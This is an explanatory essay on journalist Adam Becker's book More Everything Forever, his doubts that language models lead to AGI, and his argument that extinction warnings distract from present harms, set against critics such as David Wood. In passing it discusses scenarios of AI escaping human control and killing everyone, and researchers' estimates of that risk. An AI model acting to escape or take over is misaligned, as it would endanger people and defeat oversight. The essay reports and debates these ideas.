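# Adam Becker on Current AI, AGI Claims and Present-Day Harms

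## Who Adam Becker is and where he has stated his views

Adam Becker is a science journalist with a doctorate in cosmology and the author of *More Everything Forever*, which Basic Books published in April 2025. In the book, he criticizes the future of superintelligent AI, settlements across space and an end to death that technology billionaires and the thinkers around them say they are working toward. He does not think today's language models lead to a machine with general humanlike abilities, and he thinks fear of AI wiping out humanity draws attention from harm the industry is already doing. He has since repeated both views in interviews, a magazine review and a podcast.

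People use the central terms of this dispute loosely. A large language model (LLM) is a system trained on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next, and then usually trained further to follow instructions and carry out tasks. ChatGPT runs on one. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) has no agreed meaning. Some writers mean AI that can do everything people can do, and others mean AI that can do most economically valuable work, so a person may without contradiction expect one soon and the other never. Superintelligence is hypothetical AI that far exceeds people at nearly all mental tasks. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects, and many people who worry about superintelligence consider it such a risk.

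Much of this worry came out of two overlapping communities with a strong presence in the San Francisco Bay Area. The rationalists gathered around the writing of Eliezer Yudkowsky and the forum LessWrong, and were an early source of concern about superintelligence. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to find and fund ways to do the most good. Part of it works on existential risk, while other parts pay for causes such as malaria prevention. The best-known advocates of longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a leading moral priority, are effective altruists such as the philosopher William MacAskill.

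### A cosmologist in the Bay Area

Becker earned a doctorate in computational cosmology from the University of Michigan in 2012, according to the Harvard Gazette's *Know how those tech moguls want us to go to Mars?* As a child he assumed that humanity's future was in space, but he gave up the idea as he learned more. He told Hendrix (2025), in *Adam Becker Takes Aim at Silicon Valley Nonsense*, that he already doubted he would stay in academia when he began the degree, and that he had always liked explaining science to non-scientists.

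Becker first came across rationalist and effective altruist writing in graduate school, when people sent him links because they thought he was nerdy enough to enjoy it. He found it weird and untrue, and didn't pursue it further. Then he moved to the Bay Area, where he kept meeting members of both groups at parties. By early 2026 he had lived there for almost fifteen years. On Computer Says Maybe, Alix Dunn's podcast about technology and politics, he half-jokingly gave this as his reason for writing the book.

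Becker told an audience at Harvard in May 2025 that he had long thought these subcultures "mostly harmless." Press coverage helped change his mind. He saw reporters treat the predictions of Jeff Bezos, Elon Musk and Marc Andreessen as reasonable, apparently because the men were rich and therefore assumed to be clever. This scared him, and it also annoyed him because he could see the scientific mistakes. Earlier critics had mostly argued that these futures would be bad if they arrived, for example that a large Mars colony under Musk would be a company town with something like a king. Becker agreed, but he thought these critics had left out that the plans do not work, and he wanted to add that.

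Becker's training as a physicist helps with some of these topics more than others. It applies directly to the proposal to put data centers in orbit, which its promoters defend partly on the ground that space is cold. Conduction and convection need a substance to carry heat away, and a vacuum has none, so a server in orbit can lose heat only by radiation. That takes very large structures that someone has to launch and unfold. His training helps less with what a neural network can learn from text or what a brain does, and Dunn, a sympathetic host, remarked in passing that neuroscience is not Becker's area. Becker's doctorate adds little to his claims about AI, which have to stand on the arguments he gives for them.

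### The thesis of *More Everything Forever*

Becker argues that the future Silicon Valley offers is neither achievable nor desirable, and that belief in it serves the people who hold it. He calls this belief an ideology of technological salvation. By its logic, if a machine will soon solve every problem, or a colony on Mars will soon rescue the species, then almost any present harm is acceptable, and climate change or the erosion of democracy can wait. He told Hendrix that the billionaires are true believers who have found a way of seeing the world in which whatever enriches them also saves everyone else. Becker argues that global warming, inequality and the danger of nuclear war are political problems that depend on persuasion and fairness, and that neither more energy nor more intelligence is likely to settle them.

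The book's first sentence is about a dream of going to space and living forever, with AI as the means to both. The political scientist Henry Farrell (2025) recounts in *The Same Old Fantasies Behind AI and New Technology* that Becker begins with Yudkowsky, whose hopes for humanity include perfect health and immortality. Becker then turns to the futurist Ray Kurzweil, who expects a "singularity" in which human and machine merge. After his father's death, Kurzweil began to explore whether AI could one day collect a person's memories and replicate the mind. His hope depends on treating a person as software that happens to run on a brain, but Becker replies that people are their bodies. Kurzweil's forecast also relies on Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. Becker objects that this is an exponential trend, and that exponential trends end.

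Becker raises the same objection to plans for expansion into space. Bezos and others want energy use to keep growing, and see expansion beyond Earth as the way to manage it. At 3 percent a year, the rate Becker believes has held for the last few centuries, consumption doubles about every 23 years. The Sun puts out roughly twenty trillion times the power that people now use, so consumption would reach the Sun's entire output after some 44 doublings, or a little over a thousand years. In the book, Becker calculates that growth at the present rate would exhaust the light of every star in the observable universe in 3,700 years. The legal scholar Rebecca Tushnet (2026), in *What Happens to a Power Fantasy Deferred?*, quotes the passage and adds that such claims about the far future serve to justify putting energy and capital into AI now. A different growth rate would change the dates, but no fixed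 positive rate can continue forever.

Some longtermists reason by expected value, multiplying the lives at stake by the chance of saving them. If 10<sup>52</sup> people might one day exist, and a project has a one in 10<sup>40</sup> chance of securing their future, then by this reasoning the project is worth 10<sup>12</sup> lives, a thousand times more than saving a billion people today for certain. Similar calculations can make research on AI safety trillions of times more cost-effective than preventing malaria. In a passage that the political scientist Dave Karpf quotes in *Book Review*, Becker objects that the conclusion depends entirely on tiny probabilities for which there is very little evidence, while the evidence that living people need help is overwhelming. This is a good objection to arguments that rely on tiny probabilities, but it has much less force against someone who thinks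 AI may well kill everybody within a decade or two, because that person's case doesn't depend on the 10<sup>52</sup> future people.

Becker uses climate change to connect these distant hopes with present policy. In 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, suggested that climate change would not be especially hard for a powerful superintelligence to solve, since people could ask it how to make clean energy cheaply, capture carbon, and build a factory to do this on a planetary scale. Becker likens the plan to asking a genie for three wishes. Speaking to Hendrix, he granted the premise for the sake of argument but still rejected the conclusion. He argued that the world already has the technology it needs, apart from some gaps such as a good way of pulling carbon out of the air, but lacks agreement, which a superintelligence could supply only by taking over. Meanwhile, the attempt to build one uses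 more energy, some of it from coal. The publisher's description of the book, reproduced on Goodreads, also presents fear of a rogue AI as an obsession that comes at the expense of work on problems like climate change.

### A text from before November 2024

Becker submitted his final edits two or three days before the US presidential election of November 5, 2024. After that he changed only a word or two here and there, including in a line that had described J. D. Vance, by then the vice president-elect, as Donald Trump's running mate.

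Most of the AI models in use at the end of 2026 came out after Becker had finished the book, which matters for its chapters on AI. In one example, he asked ChatGPT whether the Great Wall of China is the only artificial structure visible from Spain, and it answered that the Eiffel Tower and the skyscrapers of Dubai are visible too. Ashley Yeager retold the story in Science News' *Tech billionaires' vision of an AI-dominated future is flawed*, along with Becker's forecast that such errors will continue until somebody builds an AI that understands how words connect with the things they stand for. The book could not test that forecast, which covers every later system of the kind, and the exchange is evidence about only one system on one occasion in 2024 or earlier.

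### What he has said since

In his spring 2025 interviews, Becker expressed much the same views as in the book. In the conversation Hendrix published on April 27, he called AGI an ill-defined term, said it was not coming in any meaningful sense, and predicted that the companies would announce it anyway. At Harvard a few weeks later, he said technology leaders let themselves be fooled into believing that ChatGPT and other LLMs actually think.

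In September 2025 *The Atlantic* published "The Useful Idiots of AI Doomsaying," Becker's negative review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superintelligence would kill everyone on Earth. A month later, in a recorded conversation titled *Here Lies Humanity, Dead by Fancy Autocomplete*, he and Karpf discussed everything that had annoyed them about the book.

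On January 26, 2026, Becker attended the Sundance Film Festival premiere of *Ghost in the Machine*, a documentary by Valerie Veatch in which he appears. Adams (2026), in *"Ghost in the Machine" Is a Documentary*, describes it as a 110-minute essay film about men obsessed with numbers and with quantifying human intelligence. Veatch interviewed more than forty people for the film, which traces the project of building an artificial mind back to eugenics. The linguist Emily Bender, who also appears in it, attended too. Becker told The Daily Universe, a student newspaper, that people should resist the deployment of AI because these systems produce "automated propaganda at scale for a fascist regime" (*Ghost in the Machine premieres at Sundance*, 2026). The next day, he recorded his interview with Dunn for Computer Says Maybe, in which he returned to technical questions and compared brains with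 computers at some length.

Becker hosts a weekly podcast, Dreaming Against The Machine. Judging by its episode numbering, it began in mid-April 2026. He says its purpose is to discuss realistic and hopeful futures with his guests, so that "tech oligarchs" do not set the terms of the discussion. Much of the podcast concerns AI. On August 25 he spoke with two opponents of data center construction about how to fight it, and on September 1 he spoke with Matt Scherer about the AI bubble and how to prevent a bailout when it bursts.

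A researcher named Jacob Coxon then resigned from the AI company Anthropic, stating publicly that almost everyone at the big AI companies believes the technology could kill every human being, as Merchant (2026) reported in *AI may "kill all humans," industry leaders say*. The computer scientist Cal Newport answered in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI is able to create superintelligent AI. Becker had Newport on the podcast that month to discuss where such claims come from, in *The Myth of AI Doom, with Cal Newport* (September 22, 2026). Becker's opinion had plainly not softened since the *Atlantic* review when he returned to the subject alone in *The AI Doom Sex Cult* (October 20, 2026), telling listeners why they should not take the doom narrative seriously.

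By November 17, Becker was discussing labor organizing in the tech industry with Wendy Liu, the author of *Abolish Silicon Valley*, in *The Tech Labor Movement, with Wendy Liu* (2026). When Hendrix asked him in 2025 what gave him hope, union drives among technology workers were among the first things he mentioned.

### How reviewers received the book

Karpf wrote the warmest of the early reviews. He admired how Becker often explains his subjects' ideas more clearly than they do before rebutting them, and he called the chapter on Kurzweil the most thorough demolition of the singularity he had seen. He was also glad to have a book he could give to readers who might be scared off by the acronym TESCREAL, a label for this family of ideas. Tushnet recommended the book to fellow lawyers in November 2026, a year and a half after publication.

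Admirers like Karpf and Tushnet already largely agreed with the book when they came to it. Karpf, a political scientist, says he has spent years trying to write about the same people in the same way. Tushnet's field is law. Their reviews are good evidence that Becker explains an obscure set of beliefs well, but weak evidence that he is right about what language models can become. The futurist David Wood is the more useful critic on that question because his objections address Becker's reasoning about AGI.

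## Why Becker thinks language models will not lead to AGI

Becker gives four reasons for doubting that language models will become AGI: nobody has properly defined AGI, language models produce text without understanding it, no computer can simulate a brain, and intelligence depends on having a body and living among other people. He often doesn't separate these reasons in interviews. But any one of them could be wrong without weakening the others, and they support different conclusions. If nobody can define AGI, nobody can be certain when it has arrived, but that alone doesn't prevent anyone from building very capable machines.

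### A goal without an agreed definition

Becker usually criticizes the definition of AGI in OpenAI's 2018 charter. In The Nerd Reich's *Scientist Destroys Elon Musk's Mars Fantasy* and on Computer Says Maybe, he said the charter defines AGI as something that can "reproduce any economically productive activity that humans engage in." He finds this vague, and also impoverished because people do many important things that earn no money, such as taking a walk with a friend or biking down one of Berkeley's steep hills.

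OpenAI's charter defines AGI differently, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work." Becker's version is stricter in saying "any" instead of "most," but looser in saying "reproduce" instead of "outperform." He also omits the autonomy requirement, which would exclude a chatbot that needs a person to direct every step. His complaint about walks with friends applies to either wording, but a company can describe an economic milestone without describing everything that matters in life. His complaint about vagueness is stronger. The charter doesn't specify whether to measure work by hours, wages or occupations, or whether to include nursing and plumbing, so a system could meet the definition under one interpretation and fail it under another.

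Becker told Dunn that the charter is one of the few attempts at a definition he has seen, but there are plenty of others. METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, quotes one from 1997 that required AI to be usable in nearly any industrial or military operation that would otherwise need human intelligence. In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind proposed a scale running from "emerging" to "superhuman," with narrow and general systems rated separately. They deliberately looked at what a system can do and ignored how it does it, according to Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*

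Becker also mocked a recent paper that tried to supply the missing definition of AGI but contained "hallucinated references." He didn't name it, but he very probably meant the one that Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety and many coauthors released in October 2025, because critics online had accused it of citing nonexistent papers. Invented references are a reason to doubt how carefully the paper was written, but they don't show that its definition is bad.

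Hendrycks and his coauthors define AGI as AI that matches the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They score models on ten abilities, including general knowledge, mathematics, reasoning, memory and speed, each worth up to 10 percent of the total score. The abilities come from a theory psychologists use to classify human mental abilities. GPT-4 scored 27 percent and GPT-5 scored 57 percent. Current models scored almost zero on storing long-term memories because they do not keep learning from one conversation to the next.

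Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna criticized the paper on their podcast. They objected that psychologists developed such tests for people, and that anyone who gives them to a machine has to show that they still measure the same thing. One test of working memory asks the system to add a number to a short list and then reverse it. Bender joked that her Python script must be 1 percent AGI. The definition also has critics who do not share Becker's outlook. *A bad definition of AGI*, a post on the rationalist forum LessWrong, calls it "very broken." *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) praises the definition for stating exactly whom the machine has to match, but objects that it leaves unclear whether a system may wait for a person to prompt it.

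Becker is right that the term "AGI" has no settled meaning. This is a good reason to distrust any company that announces AGI, but it is weak support for his view that AGI isn't coming, since that prediction also requires a definition. Becker himself takes AGI to mean a machine like Commander Data, the android from *Star Trek*. He thinks this is what people who talk about AGI really want, and that the official definitions are a respectable way of not admitting it. By that standard, AGI might never arrive even if computers took over most office work. Becker told Hendrix in April 2025 that Altman expected AGI within four years, but Becker and Altman could look at the same machine in 2029 and both consider themselves right. OpenAI itself now seems less attached to the term. According to heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026), the new principles OpenAI published in April 2026 give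 AGI less weight than its charter did.

### Text without understanding

Becker calls today's systems automatic text and image generators. In an interview with Riley, in *More Everything Forever, MORE MORE MORE!*, he said their text "reinscribes all of the same biases that humans have." On this view, a language model reproduces a kind of average of the culture it learned from, including its prejudices, without understanding the world the words describe. He explains ChatGPT's false output that the Eiffel Tower is visible from Spain in the same way. The model can produce sentences about Paris and Spain, but it doesn't connect them with two places several hundred miles apart.

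Some technology leaders expect more training data to fix such errors. According to Science News, Becker replies in the book that the internet now contains a lot of faulty text written by chatbots. A model trained on this text learns earlier models' mistakes and passes its own on to the next model. After enough repetitions, some models could collapse into nonsense, and existing biases could become stronger.

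In *The most dangerous book about AI ever written*, David Wood (2025) argues that training data is less of an obstacle than Becker thinks. He points to carefully constructed synthetic data and to methods that have a model reason step by step before it answers. In mathematics and programming, a computer can often check the result, so developers can discard wrong answers and train the model on correct ones. Checking is much harder for a historical essay or a judgment about which of two findings matters more. Becker's suggestion that models might get worse has not held up, but his forecast that errors would continue has held up reasonably well. Fabricated references became much more common in scientific papers after researchers took up language models.

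The idea that language models can only produce something average is hard to reconcile with their record in mathematics. Even Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, acknowledge that the models have correctly solved some open problems.

A model can't solve an open problem by averaging the solutions in its training data, because nobody has written a solution. It may well combine known techniques, but so do mathematicians. These successes bear less on Becker's claim that the models do not understand how words connect with things, because that connection matters least in mathematics, and a reader can check each step of a proof whether or not its author understood it.

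Quattrociocchi and colleagues argue that success at particular tasks, however impressive, is not sufficient evidence of general intelligence. This seems right, and it defends the claim that today's models are not AGI, but it doesn't support the claim that the models' work is mediocre.

The invented references support Becker's argument more strongly. By a conservative estimate, papers in four large online collections contained about 147,000 of them in 2025 alone. A language model can produce a plausible author, title and journal for an article that doesn't exist, much as it can write that the Eiffel Tower is within sight of Spain. This looks much like the machine Becker describes. But a count of errors doesn't show whether they come from a permanent limit of language models or a weakness that later models will not have.

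### The brain as a calculation

Becker's argument about the brain is the most numerical of the four. On Computer Says Maybe, he said the brain has around 100 billion neurons, guessed that it has at least ten times as many synapses, the connections between them, and estimated that it contains something like a trillion trillion molecules. He said he was speaking from memory. The usual estimates are about 86 billion neurons and roughly 100 trillion synapses, or over a thousand synapses per neuron. His figure for molecules is also too low. A brain contains about 1.1 kilograms of water, and 18 grams of water hold 6 × 10<sup>23</sup> molecules, so the water alone contains nearly 40 trillion trillion.

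Nvidia's Blackwell, an AI chip announced in 2024, has 208 billion transistors. The table shows how many of these chips it would take to have one transistor for each part of the brain.

| Part of the brain | Becker's figure | Better estimate | Chips needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | about 100 billion | about 86 billion | less than one |
| Synapses | at least ten times the neurons | about 100 trillion | about 500 |
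| Molecules | about a trillion trillion | about 40 trillion trillion | about 200 trillion |

Large data centers have many more than 500 chips, and Becker accepts that matching the brain's numbers of neurons and synapses is not hopeless. But he objects that a transistor is nothing like a synapse. A transistor in a digital chip is either on or off, while a synapse has many states and responds to neurotransmitters and much else. He concludes that a simulation would have to go down to the level of molecules, which no computer could manage. Becker, a physicist, adds that quantum computers wouldn't help.

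If the simulation must include every molecule, Becker is right, and the corrected figures strengthen his case. But he moves too quickly from synapses to molecules. A computer can represent a quantity with many states by using more digits, and engineers calculate the flow of air over a wing without following each molecule. Some molecular detail in the brain may still matter to thought, but that is a question for neuroscience that counting molecules doesn't answer.

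Becker anticipates a more important reply, that AGI need not copy a brain. He imagines its supporters saying they only want a machine that does the same economically productive things as people. He admits that he can't "mathematically prove" this impossible. But evolution has had a very long time to make brains and bodies efficient, and he finds it difficult to believe that something so much less complex could do everything they do.

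At this point Becker is no longer calculating but telling Dunn what he finds plausible. His intuition isn't foolish, but much of a brain's complexity serves to keep its cells alive, and evolution had to build something that runs on about 20 watts and fits through a birth canal. A data center has neither restriction. An airplane is also far simpler than a bird, and although it can't reproduce or land on a twig, it carries more and flies faster. The solutions to open mathematical problems don't affect Becker's arithmetic, since nobody simulated a brain to get them, but they weaken his intuition because a much simpler system did something that no person had yet managed.

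### Bodies, surroundings and other people

Becker doubts that even a perfect simulation of the brain would be enough for AGI. He argues that what we call intelligence includes a constant exchange between the body and its surroundings, and remembers disliking a meme that showed a brain with its nerves hanging off and called the body its space suit. He also sees intelligence as social. He calls the idea that it belongs primarily to individuals a pernicious myth, and says the great power of the human species is its ability to work together.

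Hendrycks and his coauthors take the opposite view. Their definition leaves out movement and touch because it is supposed to measure the mind, not the quality of its sensors and limbs. Becker would deny that anyone can separate the mind from the body so neatly.

His argument is strongest for work that people do with their hands. If "economically valuable work" includes wiring a house or lifting a patient out of bed, language models can't do it alone, and someone will have to build good robots too. The argument is weaker for desk work, because language models learn from an enormous written record of what people have seen and touched, much as a person blind from birth can learn a great deal about color by talking to people who see. That record also covers social life, and models now often work in teams with people and with one another. Becker would say that reading about a life is no substitute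 for living one. This is surely true of knowing what it is like to be a person, but he would still need to show which tasks models can't do as a result.

Neither a language model's success in mathematics nor its invented references show whether it needs a body or lived experience to reach AGI. Pure mathematics requires less of a body than almost any other human activity. A model may invent references because it lacks the experience a person gains by working with colleagues, or because nobody has trained it well enough to check them.

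### What Becker concedes

The podcast episode in which Becker made most of these arguments is called "AGI is Scientifically Impossible," and its description in Computer Says Maybe's *Fantasy Factory* applies the same phrase to "disembodied immortal life in AI utopia." But when Dunn asked him to explain why AGI would never appear, Becker said he wanted to be careful. He said people might conceivably build a machine that does, says and even feels everything people do, depending on what counts as a machine, though he doesn't think it would be anything like a modern computer.

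Becker had been just as cautious when Riley asked whether he thought the whole project of artificial intelligence was bogus. He said he was not calling the quest to build an AI foolish or doomed to failure, and that it is worth finding out what kind of machine, if any, could do everything humans do. But he rejects the naive idea of intelligence he found among the people in his book, and he thinks it won't help them achieve what they want.

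Becker was less measured in StarTalk's *AGI, Immortality, & Visions of the Future with Adam Becker*, where he and his hosts dismissed the idea of a godlike AI as incoherent. That doesn't rule out a humanlike machine. His considered position is that today's methods are very unlikely to produce AGI, though people can easily come away from his interviews thinking he has shown it to be impossible.

### Wood's charge that the book attacks straw men

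Wood gives "three cheers" to Becker's warnings about the billionaires' power, certainty and plans for Mars, but he thinks the book repeatedly argues against a weak version of the worry about superintelligence. His first example is the idea that AI would need to copy a brain. Wood says developers no longer specify in detail what a system should do. They grow it by training, and its abilities emerge. In his view, what matters is whether the system can observe, predict, plan and learn from the results.

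Wood makes a similar complaint about Becker's claim that intelligence is not a single quantity. Becker argues that the singularity depends on treating intelligence as a number that a machine can increase, and he told Riley that a world-class string theorist wouldn't necessarily be good at research on AI or longevity. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) points out that psychologists do have a concept of general intelligence, based on the finding that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. Wood doesn't think the danger depends on intelligence being a single quantity. He imagines a chimpanzee reassuring its friends that chimpanzees will stay in control of their own future because no single number captures all the ways in which humans outperform them.

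The joke is a fair reply, because an AI could escape human control without being better than people at everything. But Becker's point still counts against a runaway process in which each machine designs a smarter one, since a machine might be brilliant at other things and poor at designing machines.

Wood also says that the end of Moore's law is beside the point, because progress doesn't have to follow a smooth curve and companies can connect more chips, design new kinds and improve the software. Becker and his hosts on StarTalk acknowledged that computers are still getting more powerful because companies add and stack chips. This part of Wood's charge is only partly fair, since Kurzweil does base his forecast on exponential curves and Becker is therefore attacking a view that someone holds. But Becker is wrong if he thinks that refuting Kurzweil also refutes people who never relied on the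 curves.

Wood thinks the tipping point will come when AI can improve the design of further AI, and he expects huge new uncertainty after that. Becker's arguments about the brain and Moore's law don't rule this out, but Wood doesn't show that it is close. He lists improvements that are still possible, such as better chips, more data and new architectures, but even together they might not produce a machine that can do its designers' job.

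Wood's most serious charge is that when Becker finds experts who won't put a number on the chance of catastrophe, he goes from being uncertain about the danger to being unconcerned about it. Wood compares this to people who notice that climate forecasts disagree and decide there is plenty of time. The comparison is harsh, since climate scientists have measured a warming that is already under way, and nobody has measured a superintelligence. But the charge is hard to avoid, because Becker concedes that a machine might one day do everything people do, and he can't prove that it won't be a computer. He would need to say how unlikely he thinks this is and why it is unlikely enough to ignore, and his intuition about complexity is weak evidence.

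## Why Becker thinks talk of extinction hides present harms and corporate power

Becker thinks people who warn that AI will kill everyone are wrong, and that they help the companies they warn about. His argument has four premises:

1. The extinction scenario has no scientific support.
2. People who expect doom and people who expect utopia both assume that superintelligence is coming.
3. This assumption makes AI companies look powerful and their plans look inevitable.
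4. Attention and money then go to an imaginary catastrophe instead of the damage that AI and its owners are doing now.

The last of these is the distraction argument, which Gebru and Bender also make in their own ways. It depends heavily on the first. Even proof that fear of extinction crowds out concern about pollution or wages would not show that the fear is a distraction unless it is also unfounded.

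### The review in The Atlantic

Becker made much of this argument in his review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book for *The Atlantic*, which ran the review under two headlines. One was "What AI's Doomers and Utopians Have in Common." The other called the doomsayers "useful idiots," a rude term for people who sincerely serve a cause without understanding whose it is, so it doesn't imply that the two men are lying.

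In a passage that Book Marks reproduces, Becker wrote that they "fail to make an evidence-based scientific case for their claims" and rely instead on assertions and shaky analogies. Karpf recounts that when he and Becker discussed the book, their main complaint was that it never properly defines intelligence. Some people who know AI safety well were also disappointed. In *More Was Possible*, Collier found the book less coherent than its authors' earlier writing, with examples that don't quite make sense and premises they don't fully explain.

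A danger can be real even if a book about it is bad. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) uses the word "unsettled," which is fairer than "wrong" because an unsettled question could go either way. Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who once led alignment work at OpenAI, now sees a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term, according to *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026). His opinion is not a scientific demonstration either, but nobody can run an experiment on a machine that doesn't exist, so it is just as hard to show that the machine would be safe.

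Becker's claim that doomers and utopians have a lot in common is better supported. Yudkowsky hopes for a superintelligence that turns out well, and Farrell quotes him describing mansions with robotic servants for everyone as the least that people should imagine. Farrell also mentions that Altman thinks Yudkowsky deserves a Nobel Prize. Altman gave his reasons in 2023, saying that Yudkowsky had interested many people in AGI, helped DeepMind find funding and influenced the decision to start OpenAI. This is probably the best evidence that someone who warns of extinction can be useful to the companies he fears.

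Still, the two sides do not agree that superintelligence is inevitable. The title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book begins with "if," and they want governments to make sure that nobody builds superintelligence. They may share the companies' expectation that it will be built, but they aren't advertising for those companies when they warn of disaster and ask governments to stop the work.

### The harms Becker wants people to see

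In his interview with Hendrix, Becker said the harms that deserve the attention include data centers' energy use and bosses' control over workers. In his view, executives want to replace their workers because a company that depends on its workers can't be entirely under its owners' control, and AI offers "perfect control from the boardroom." Becker doesn't expect this to work, so the harm would come from the attempt.

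He was also worried about AI in government. Hendrix brought up a report that Elon Musk's team had used AI to search federal employees' messages for hostility to Trump. Becker said that people who expect AI to take over most of the government's functions have no reason to worry about dismantling it. He added that there was "pretty compelling evidence" that the administration had asked ChatGPT what its tariff rates should be. The evidence is weaker than that. People had noticed that chatbots suggested a similar formula when asked, which doesn't show where the administration got its formula.

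Becker sees the wealth of a few men behind all of this. He told Hendrix that Altman's stated goal for OpenAI is to accumulate nearly all the wealth in the world. He seems to have been referring to a 2023 *New York Times* profile, which described Altman's idea that OpenAI would capture much of the world's wealth and then redistribute it. Becker left out the promised redistribution, which is relevant even though readers may well doubt that it would happen.

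In the book, Becker calls for eliminating billionaires' fortunes, which he argues would make the country more stable. He warns the rich that revolutions of every kind tend to be bad for them. He also wants the Democratic Party to be less comfortable with big business, and he supports unions in the technology industry and resistance to the deployment of AI. On Better Offline's *More, Everything, Forever With Adam Becker* (2026), he said that in a good future, people would certainly have taken power away from the technology billionaires. He said he was still figuring out the rest, and he is much clearer about what he opposes than about how to get rid of it.

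Few of these proposals require agreeing with Becker about AGI. Someone who expects superintelligence within five years has an even stronger reason to keep a few billionaires from controlling it.

### Climate change and the three wishes

Becker's favorite example of an imagined future excusing present damage is Altman's suggestion that people could ask a superintelligence how to fix the climate. He told Hendrix that Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, had said much the same thing. Schmidt expected the world to miss its climate goals anyway because people are not organized to meet them, and he preferred to bet on AI solving the problem rather than hold AI back to save energy. Becker also thinks the obstacle is how people are organized, but he draws the opposite conclusion about betting on AI.

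Becker replies that the world lacks agreement, not technology. He points to documents showing that multinational corporations worked to slow and reverse climate policy. A cleverer plan would face the same opponents, and Becker doesn't want a superintelligence to overrule them. In her review of the book, Tushnet similarly notes that it is profitable to pretend technology is always the solution, a habit the writer Evgeny Morozov calls "solutionism."

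Becker is right that intelligence doesn't produce agreement. Very intelligent people have been explaining climate change to legislators for decades. But he separates technology from politics too sharply, as his own remarks about solar power show. On Better Offline, he said that solar and battery technology had become great, that he believed solar was now the cheapest source of energy, and that the transition would go even faster if governments stopped subsidizing fossil fuels. Politics mattered because governments helped make solar cheap, but once it was cheap, even a utility manager who didn't care about the climate had a reason to buy it. A machine that found a cheap way to make steel without coal, or to pull carbon out of the air, would also reduce the need for persuasion.

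His argument is much stronger against the bet itself, because the emissions from a coal-powered data center are certain and immediate, while the rescue depends on a machine that may never exist and on people following its advice.

This is an odd example to use against people who fear extinction, though. Altman and Schmidt used promises to justify using more energy, whereas Yudkowsky wants to shut down the largest data centers. He would also agree with Becker that nobody should want a superintelligence to take over the world, since he wrote his book to prevent that. The climate example shows that hope can distract people from a present problem, but not that fear does.

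### Does fear of extinction crowd out other worries?

Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this in three preregistered online survey experiments with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic danger, described its immediate effects on society or emphasized its benefits, and then reported how worried they were about various risks.

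The headlines about catastrophe made participants more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about immediate harms such as bias, misinformation and lost jobs. Participants were much more concerned about the immediate harms than about catastrophe, whatever they had read.

This is strong evidence against the simplest version of the distraction argument, in which people have a fixed amount of worry, so worrying about extinction leaves less for present harms. It is weaker evidence about the effect of years of news coverage, because participants read only a few headlines in a survey. Hoes was careful in the University of Zurich announcement to say that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

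Advocates have found that talking about extinction isn't a very good way to get attention. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who work for advocacy and campaign organizations, concluded that messages about existential risk had not produced lasting public mobilization. People tend to avoid thinking about death, and they find it hard to relate the story to their own lives. Messages about jobs, relationships and mental health raised concern more. The public response in September 2026 suggests that this can change, but for most of the time Becker has been making his argument, talk of extinction did not distract the public much.

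Surveys can't show what happens to money, lobbying or law, where a distraction would do the most damage. Senators have limited staff and foundations have limited budgets, so if a few advisers or donors change their priorities, present harms could get less staff time and money even while the public goes on worrying about them. *Sex, AI, and the Apocalypse* (Duncan, 2026), a hostile history of the rationalists by a software engineer, traces both the movement's money and its entry into government.

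Public interest in extinction from AI rose suddenly in spring 2023, which allows a rough test of Becker's claim. Google searches for "AI ethics" and "algorithmic bias" went up afterward. In 2021, the Ford Foundation had given the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $570,000 over five years. In August 2023, it gave the group $1.33 million over three years. That November, ten American foundations announced they would spend more than $200 million on AI's present effects on society.

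Anyone who expected the groups' funding to disappear was wrong, but this doesn't prove that fear of extinction did no harm. ChatGPT had increased interest in every question about AI, foundations plan their grants months ahead, and the groups might have received more money if nobody had talked about extinction.

The record in government is more mixed. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 covered bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs as well as dangers from the most powerful models. A few days later, Britain held an international summit on AI safety, where three of the four roundtables about risks were on subjects close to existential risk. Its organizers said that other bodies were better placed to handle bias and misinformation. Becker could fairly cite the summit, but he could not blame the doomers for the end of the executive order, which President Trump revoked on his first day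 back in office.

By September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had proposed banning superintelligence and temporarily pausing the development of advanced AI. *The AI safety vibe shift* (Newton, 2026) quotes Sanders complaining that "Big Tech companies are losing control of the technology they are developing." Sanders has spent his career attacking billionaires, and fear of superintelligence hasn't distracted him from them. His bill would do little for a worker unfairly rejected by an algorithm, but it would restrain the companies Becker most wants to restrain.

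### Who gains from the warnings

The hardest test of Becker's premise about corporate power came that same month, when two senior Anthropic researchers publicly backed Coxon. He had resigned from the company on September 8, saying that it and OpenAI were gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10 percent and said the company had no plan yet for making a superintelligence safe. Samuel Marks said that more senior employees tended to worry more. By Newton's count, Coxon's post drew 159 million views and Hubinger's 41 million.

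Many people suspected that the new warnings were a sales pitch, since Anthropic was worth $965 billion and preparing to sell shares to the public, and saying that a product might end the world makes it sound powerful. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, applied the distraction argument to these warnings. In her view, presenting a choice between apocalypse and redemption encourages people to ignore data centers and AI weapons while executives get very rich.

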